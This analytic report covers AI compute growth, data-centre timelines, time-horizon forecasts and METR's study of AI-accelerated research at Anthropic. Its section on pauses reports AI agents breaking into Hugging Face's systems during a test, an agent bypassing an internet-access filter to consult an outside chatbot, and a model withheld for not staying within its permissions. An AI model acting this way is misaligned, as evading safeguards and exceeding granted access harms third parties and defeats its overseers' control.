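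The record for the largest site can therefore be far from its trend. At the end of September 2027, Epoch's fitted line should be at nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, while the largest actual site would still have about 1.1 million. Three months later, the record would have more than tripled to 3.7 million, somewhat below the fitted line but within its margin of error. Anyone looking only at the record would conclude in September that growth had collapsed, and could conclude in December that it had accelerated.

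Training compute also grows in steps because developers train very large base models only occasionally. If available compute grows smoothly by a factor of 4.6 a year and a developer starts such a run every 18 months, each run uses about ten times as much compute as the last. Between runs, the developer's models improve through reasoning training, better algorithms and more inference compute.

Developers can make these steps less abrupt in two ways. The first is to link several sites for one run, which Epoch AI describes as uncommon so far and demonstrated only below the frontier. Reasoning training suits this better than pretraining because much of the work is copies of the model attempting problems, and the copies can be far apart. The second is to move chips from other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI could enlarge its biggest run considerably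 without waiting for a new building if it left less compute for users and experiments.

### Epoch's case for growth to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030 and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same increase in scale as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI separately estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow.

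| Constraint | What could be available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | (set by present chips and networks) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

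Latency means the unavoidable delays within the calculation. In each update of the network, data must pass through all the layers and back before the next update can begin. Larger models need more updates. Processing more text per update reduces the number needed, but only up to a point, so beyond some size a training run could not finish in a reasonable time however many chips it had.

Epoch expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. If runs don't get longer, they would need about 17 gigawatts.

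In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI moved from estimating what is feasible to forecasting what is likely. It expected the largest models of 2030 to use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025, and to need around 10 gigawatts and hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its main argument is that the trend in compute has continued since 2010 through several changes of method, and that extending the trend from 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. It said the trend could break if investors' mood or regulation changed, if chips or electricity ran short, or if AI research came to be done differently, for example through automation.

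The sites already under construction make the compute figure look attainable. If Meta used all of Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents to train a single model for nine months with 8-bit numbers, the training run would use about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. However, this estimate relies on favourable assumptions throughout, including that a company would devote its largest site to one model for most of a year.

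The report's forecast for chip supply is hard to reconcile with training compute growing at its current rate until 2030. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of leading AI chips to grow 2.3 times a year, while the compute used in the largest training run grows four to five times a year. Epoch said there was room for this because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the stock. But if runs stay the same length, five years of fourfold growth would raise that share to 40%, and five years of fivefold growth would raise it above 100%. Longer runs or faster growth in chip production would help. However, according to Epoch, spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and a large acceleration in production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

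### Construction times and the length of runs

Epoch AI has also published an argument for a slowdown, based on its estimate that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A laboratory can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A very large data centre or a power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new chip factory, which becomes necessary at around $300 billion, takes four to five.

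These delays matter because investors seldom commit to a thousandfold increase in advance. They pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide whether to pay for the next. The longer each project takes, the later they can make that decision. If the simple trend continued, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but the delays move this to about 2035. Epoch applies the argument mainly to a company's total compute. A company's largest training run could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if the company gave training a larger share of its compute.

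Construction has so far been faster than this estimate. Epoch AI (2025) reported that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less, and Colossus 2 had no working capacity in September 2025, ten months before it was due to pass a million H100-equivalents. The delay at Fairwater Wisconsin and the gap in new records until autumn 2027 are evidence of slower construction. Nobody has built a 5-gigawatt campus, so the part of the argument that matters most for 2030 is still untested.

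The length of training runs has a limit that can be calculated. Suppose a developer wants a finished model on a certain date and fixes its methods and chips when the run begins. Starting earlier gives it more days of computing, but with older technology. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which together make each day's work about four times as valuable per year of waiting. For a run of *d* years, the result is therefore proportional to

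d × 4.05^(−d),

which is largest when *d* = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than a run that began later.

On the trend to date, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a margin of error from August 2025 to September 2029. But they may have stopped getting longer well short of it. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If so, longer runs are no longer adding to compute growth, and the measured trend of 1.4 times a year overstates what will follow. Developers could also then train for eight months instead of two, which would give a model four times the compute on the same chips, and people watching construction sites from outside would have no warning.

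### Money and data

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI servers costs about $44 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At those prices, the 10 gigawatts projected for the largest training run of 2030 would cost $440–500 billion. Quartz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on all their investments in 2025, with $600–700 billion expected for 2026.

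According to Epoch AI, five large technology companies were on course to start investing more than their operations bring in in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, use savings, or have others build for them. They already have others build on a large scale. At the end of 2025, the five biggest had signed leases worth $662 billion that had not yet begun, according to a Moody's figure cited in Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's construction plans and found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though such plans cost far more than the leading laboratories earn in profit.

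If the power record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, the largest site would need about 29 gigawatts in November 2030 and would cost well over a trillion dollars. No announced project comes near that. A slowdown may already be visible in the plans Epoch tracks, where the largest site for the quarter including May 2028 has 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 3.6 gigawatts the trend gives for that month. Epoch still expects computing capacity to return roughly to its trend by early 2028, because better chips will make up part of the difference.

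Data could limit pretraining even where there is enough money. Nesov's calculation starts from the rule that training compute *C* is about 6*ND*. Most frontier models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their network for each token. They get more from each FLOP but need more text. For a model that uses one part in 32 at a time, he estimates that the best ratio is about 240 tokens for each parameter in use, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Putting *N* = *D*/240 into the rule gives

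D = √(40C),

so a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ about 1,400 trillion. Two model families released in 2025 had training sets of 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit. That nearly covers the smaller run and falls well short of the larger.

Epoch agrees that human-written public text may run out before 2030, but doubts that this will stop compute from growing. It expects developers to use images, audio and video, and to do more reasoning training, in which models generate most of their own training data. Training runs would then still use the compute, but loss formulas fitted to ordinary text would predict the results less accurately. Nesov has only moderate confidence in his data forecast, because developers now have a reason to look for ways to learn more from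 the same text, and may find them.

### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov's argument combines these limits but depends mainly on cost. In early 2025 he estimated that the systems due to train frontier models in 2026 would be about 160 times as fast as those used in 2022, an increase of 3.55 times a year. Much of that increase came from higher spending. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. If costs kept rising at that pace, one would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he thought barely possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay for unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then.

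Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. Training systems would have become roughly 2,000 times as fast from 2022 to 2028, but at 1.4 times a year the next factor of 2,000 would take 22 years, until about 2050. He argued that if scaling has not produced some important ability by 2028, the wait for it could be long.

He has since revised this forecast. In a discussion of the original argument, he accepted that spending would keep rising slowly, which brings the second factor of 2,000 forward to about 2045. Later he moved the start of the slowdown earlier, because the old trend implied a 5-gigawatt training system in 2028 and he saw no sign that anyone would have one. He expected 2 gigawatts instead. In his revised forecast, growth slows a little after 2026 and much more after 2028–2030, and the industry reaches in 2030 the level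 that the old trend gave for 2028. That would still allow models of 2029–2031 to use 100 to 400 times the compute of the best models available in late 2025.

The November ranking supports the revision, since its largest site for 2028 is just above 2 gigawatts. His original doubts about reasoning training look weaker. In 2025 he suspected that it mostly brought out what base models could already do, but he later acknowledged that it had delivered a great deal that year. The part about money is the hardest to judge because it depends on how much AI earns, and high revenue would postpone the plateau.

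Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts hardly differ for the next two years, because companies have already ordered the chips and poured much of the concrete for the sites planned for 2027 and early 2028. The forecasts diverge for models from 2029 onward. Growth of 3.3 times a year from Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 would give over 100 million by the end of 2030, while growth of 1.4 times a year would give about 10 million.

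### Pauses and withheld models

Hardware limits how early a model can arrive, and in 2026 safety problems caused further delays. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

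A broader pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access during a training run and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay for the public was short.

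Pauses of this length hardly affect a capability index, since two weeks of progress at 14 ECI points a year is about half a point. The effect of a longer pause is harder to predict, because data center construction would continue while training stopped. With compute growing 4.6 times a year, the first large run after a three-month pause could be almost one and a half times as large as the run it replaced, and the larger capability gain would make up for part of the delay.

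Developers also have models that the public can't use. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, all from an unreleased model. Outsiders could see that something new was possible, but they couldn't give the model the same tests as its predecessors.

Withholding models can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 14 points a year, and it normally releases a new model every three months, each 3.5 points better than the last. If it skips two releases, users get nothing new for nine months and then a model that is 10.5 points better. This looks like a leap compared with the previous release, but the formula for jump size gives zero because it measures the gain against the trend over time.

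A change in the delay before release can create a false jump. If the public usually gets models six months after they are ready, and the developer then releases its newest one at once, the public record rises 7 points above its trend. This is a half-year jump under the formula, although nothing unusual happened inside the company. A change from quick releases to slow ones would look like stagnation.

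Competition limits both effects, because the highest public score keeps rising as long as one leading developer keeps releasing models. The effects would be largest if several companies delayed releases at the same time, either by agreement or after a scare that affected them all. Distinguishing a jump caused by a change in release policy from a jump in capability requires either the date each model finished training or scores that include internal models, and developers have published little of either.

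## How are trends turned into dates, and how have such forecasts done?

Most dated forecasts about AI extend a measured trend to a chosen milestone. If METR's time-horizon trend continues, models will be able to complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by some point between early 2027 and spring 2028. Forecasters disagree mostly about whether growth will continue and whether test tasks resemble real work. Extensions of the time-horizon trend have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, while *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario, predicted faster progress on the same measure than occurred. In OpenAI's own research, AI agents succeed much less often than benchmarks suggest, and how fast they seem to improve depends on the success rate required.

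### From a doubling time to a date

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the wait for a milestone is

wait = doubling time × log₂(milestone / present value).

In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The table shows the resulting dates for several doubling times and starting values.

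| Starting value | Success rate | Doubling time | Date for one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 (Mythos) | 50% | 89 days | March 2027 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 (Mythos) | 50% | 4 months | June 2027 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 (Mythos) | 50% | 7 months | April 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | presumably 50% | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
| 4 hours, May 2026 (Mythos) | 80% | 4 months | February 2028 |
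| 4 hours, May 2026 (Mythos) | 80% | 7 months | June 2029 |

The starting value affects the dates less than the doubling time does. If Mythos's true horizon was 32 hours, the first three dates come one doubling, or three to seven months, sooner. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 89 days makes the date more than a year later, and the difference grows as the target horizon gets longer. For a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), the date is January 2028 with the 89-day doubling time and mid-2030 with the seven-month one.

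The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update. They are a useful check but not yet a firm starting point, because METR has few human timings for tasks this long. In the January version of its task set, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

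In March 2025, METR expected AI to reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach one month in mid-2029. At the faster pace measured since then, it would get there about two years earlier.

An exponential trend also assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard to achieve. Fithian and Nguyen found that this is not true for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. They fitted another model to METR's data, and it predicted success better overall than the standard curve. Nobody knows how the difficulty changes between week-long and month-long tasks, for which there are hardly any human timings.

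### Dates from the capability index

Forecasters can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to predict when AI will be able to do a task only after someone has linked that task to a score. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 195 two years later, but a company couldn't tell from a score of 195 alone what it could delegate.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Epoch's rate of 14 points a year then implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and the 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the index implies one every 3.7 months. Going from Mythos's 4 hours to 167 hours would take 27 points, which at those rates would happen between the end of 2027 and spring 2028.

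This agrees with the four-month row of the table but doesn't independently confirm it, since the rule comes from METR's own measurements. However, the ECI covers many more benchmarks, so its growth rate depends less on a few long software tasks.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

All these dates assume that growth continues at the same rate, although compute may grow more slowly from about 2028 because of cost and construction times. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to time horizons. Their model has two parts. The first says that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute:

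Y = F(AC),

where *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from better algorithms. The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve. With *E* growing quickly, the growth rate of *A* settles within months at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a laboratory's research compute, it follows that

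growth rate of Y = ε (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute,

where *ε* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long even without better algorithms.

Time horizons and compute both grew at fairly steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so the ratio between their growth rates must have been fairly steady too. If that ratio stays the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A developer whose compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold would see horizons double every 14 months instead of every 7. The developer would have less compute both for training and for the experiments that improve algorithms.

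To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, so the evidence for a constant multiplier is only moderate.

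The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend, and at 80% success it is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. In a version with diminishing returns to compute, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

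If Faisal's report is right, Astra reached a one-week horizon in 2026. The old trend predicted this for about 2028, and the model for about 2030. The early result is evidence against the constant multiplier, but it doesn't test the predicted slowdown, which was not due to start until 2028. Horizons began growing much faster after 2024 without a matching change in the growth of compute, so something else, probably reasoning training, must have increased the gain from each unit of compute. Another such increase could follow, or the extra gain could run out.

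With the faster recent pace, the same mechanism produces much shorter delays. If horizons double every four months from Mythos's 16 hours and the growth rate halves in January 2028, the one-month horizon still arrives in June 2027, before the slowdown. A one-year horizon moves from September 2028 to May 2029, a delay of eight months. The paper's multi-year delays therefore depend heavily on how far models have advanced when compute slows.

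In the model, compute is also the only limit on algorithmic research, so AI systems that do research cannot speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Could the trend be an S-curve?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The researchers fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then flattens. They estimated that the midpoint was 6 June 2025, already in the past.

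The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The method of comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, and the few newest models dominate those errors. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizons, so that a model with a horizon of seconds counts as much as one with a horizon of hours. Both scores also come from the data used for fitting, so they are weak evidence of how well either curve predicts future horizons.

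The S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a horizon of about 3 hours, so the ceiling can hardly be above 6 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month the paper appeared. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out the curve. METR found a horizon of 16 hours or more for Mythos, which does rule out this particular curve.

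Ge and colleagues' second model has a better rationale. It multiplies the base model's ability by the gain from reasoning, and gives each its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially as long as new technologies take off while older ones flatten, and that growth stops once the last one flattens. In their fit, the base-model curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

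In November, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. This is early evidence against a plateau that began in the summer, but a few months of data can't rule out one that begins later. Past exponential growth may have depended on a new technique every few years. Curves fitted to time horizons can't predict whether research will produce another one as important as reasoning training.

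### Dated forecasts for general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, are harder to compare because the definitions differ. On 26 July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

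The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it reported a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier questions. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave an 80% chance. The experts' median answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one occupation would be enough to delay the date.

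The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), horizons on a METR-style scale exceed a working year by the end of 2027 because AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He worries that reasoning training and inference compute, which drove much of the recent gain, can't keep growing so fast.

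Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, combined the fast and slow views in an argument from early 2025. He estimated that training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. Five years of this would multiply GPT-4's effective compute by about 250,000, roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected the money and research staff behind this growth to run short around 2030. He argued that by then either AI would have become good enough to speed up its own development, or progress would slow considerably.

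This supports forecasts that put a large share of their probability before about 2030. If each tenfold increase in training compute has the same chance of producing a given ability, that chance per year depends on how fast compute grows. At 4.6-fold annual growth, a developer covers two-thirds of a tenfold step each year, measured on a log scale. At 1.4-fold growth it covers about one-seventh, so the yearly chance is less than a quarter as large. Todd recognises that his two outcomes aren't the only ones. AI could speed up research just enough to offset slower compute growth, keeping progress at about its old pace.

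### How earlier forecasts turned out

In early 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the next generation of models would bring a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 had used about ten times the compute of earlier models, and almost no released model had gone far beyond it since. The new generation would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every five months, a tenfold increase in compute was equivalent to 17 months of algorithmic progress. Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave more than two years of progress by December.

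The large models were released, but they were not the main source of the gains. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API in July. It was slow and expensive, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI could get more from additional reasoning training than from a larger base model. The forecast had also expected much more reasoning training, so it was partly right about the cause.

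Epoch's forecast was nearly right about the amount of progress. It expected more progress by the end of 2025 than in the period since GPT-4, during which the best ECI score had risen by 16.5 points. Matching that rise would have meant a score of about 159. GPT-5 scored 150 in August, and at 14 points a year the frontier would have reached 159 in about March 2026, three months later than forecast.

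The predictions for individual benchmarks were further off. Epoch's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Epoch's median forecast for FrontierMath was 75%, but OpenAI reported about 40% on its three easier tiers for GPT-5.2 in December. A model that solved the SWE-bench problems honestly may not have been able to reach 90%. In February 2026, OpenAI found that at least 59% of the 138 problems it had audited, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions.

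The forecast was most clearly wrong about long tasks. It predicted that another two years of progress would probably not bring meaningful agency and coherence over long contexts within reach. But over the next 15 months, the best time horizon on METR's software tasks rose from about one hour to at least 16 hours.

METR's Ajeya Cotra also underestimated this trend. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, so she had already allowed for some acceleration. By March the forecast seemed much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. A horizon of a 40-hour working week for Astra would be at her 80th percentile, which would make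 her forecast low but not a failure, especially since METR has changed its task set.

The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. This weakens the case for relying on the panel's sense of how fast AI is progressing, but it doesn't show that the panel's date for AGI is too late, because models could do very well on benchmarks and still fail in some occupations.

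*AI 2027* erred in the other direction on time horizons. According to Naam, its chart had models completing tasks of several months by now. If that means two working months, a model with a horizon of one week is three doublings behind, or about 11 months at the current pace. The gap is wider at the 80% success rate that Naam uses. But the scenario looks too slow on another measure. Mowshowitz says METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Because the scenario is too fast on one measure and too slow on another, any single grade for it is misleading.

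### OpenAI's research tasks

The forecasts so far concern benchmarks, while OpenAI's figures cover its researchers' actual work. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives agents' success rates between August and October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time but succeeded only 29% of the time at creating environments for training and testing models.

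Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark extrapolations are misleading about both the present level of AI and its growth. His 80% horizons are 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on the ECI are about 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

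The argument about the level is convincing. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and Lee adds that the goals of real work may change along the way. METR had expected a gap because it times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may do the same job in as little as a tenth of the time. That could explain a factor of 10, but it leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

A gap in level delays a forecast date without changing the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more for long-range forecasts, and it depends on the success rate he chose. A rough way to check this dependence is to draw a METR-style curve through OpenAI's two results for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

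| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents at OpenAI improved almost as fast as models on METR's chart, but at 80% they hardly improved. The second row is the weaker estimate because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, although its October value matches Naam's adjusted figure.

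Part of the difference may come from tasks that fail whatever their length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. If 15% of tasks fail this way, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon will then be short and grow slowly even while it gets much better at long tasks. Naam adjusts for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. His measure is still the relevant one for a manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, since a failure caused by an ambiguous request harms the manager as much as one caused by the agent.

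OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports. This caution applies at both success rates. Giving each new model the same set of old assignments would remove that doubt.

For these data, the simple method puts a one-month horizon on OpenAI's research work at about May 2029 at 50% success. On METR's tasks, the recent pace gives 2027. At 80% success and a doubling time of 19 months, the date for OpenAI's work is 2041. Seven months of data can't support a forecast 15 years ahead, but the gap in horizon length and the growth at 50% success are both consistent with a delay of about two years between benchmarks and comparable real work.

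## Is AI research by AI already speeding progress, and could it cause a jump?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimates that since October 2025 the company's models have improved about twice as fast as in the year and a half before. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence from the public report. An unusually large training run or a late benefit from reasoning training could explain some of the improvement in scores. Whether AI-driven research can sustain the speed-up depends on how quickly new algorithms become harder to find and how much research has to wait for chips. If it can, progress will accelerate, though people who see only released models may experience this as a series of jumps.

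### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many fields, headcount, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it judged too sensitive.

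The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

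The confidence interval comes from one version of the analysis. METR also ran versions that used other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks or left out certain models. Almost all versions gave a speed-up of around two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours. Bot Mutiny reports that the full range was 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

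Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that METR's time horizons correlate well with Anthropic's index, which would make sense if the index gives heavy weight to programming by agents. METR concedes that an index restricted to well-specified, easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real gain, and that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The index can also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that mathematics scores have hardly accelerated, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

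METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which implies that algorithms improved much more than twice as fast as before. By Todd's estimates from early 2025, training compute grew fourfold a year (2 doublings) and algorithmic efficiency threefold (1.6 doublings), so effective compute doubled about 3.6 times a year. If the index rises in proportion to those doublings, a pace 1.9 times as fast requires 6.8 doublings a year. If growth in training compute still provides only two of them, the other 4.8 must come from better algorithms, three times as many as before. Even a speed-up of 1.3 would require algorithms to improve 1.7 times as fast. These growth rates describe the industry, not Anthropic, but they show how large a change in research METR's estimate implies.

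### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by warning that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

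According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing material includes estimates of how much training had accelerated, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. It also includes the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, which readers would need to check METR's claim about causes. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

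The full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

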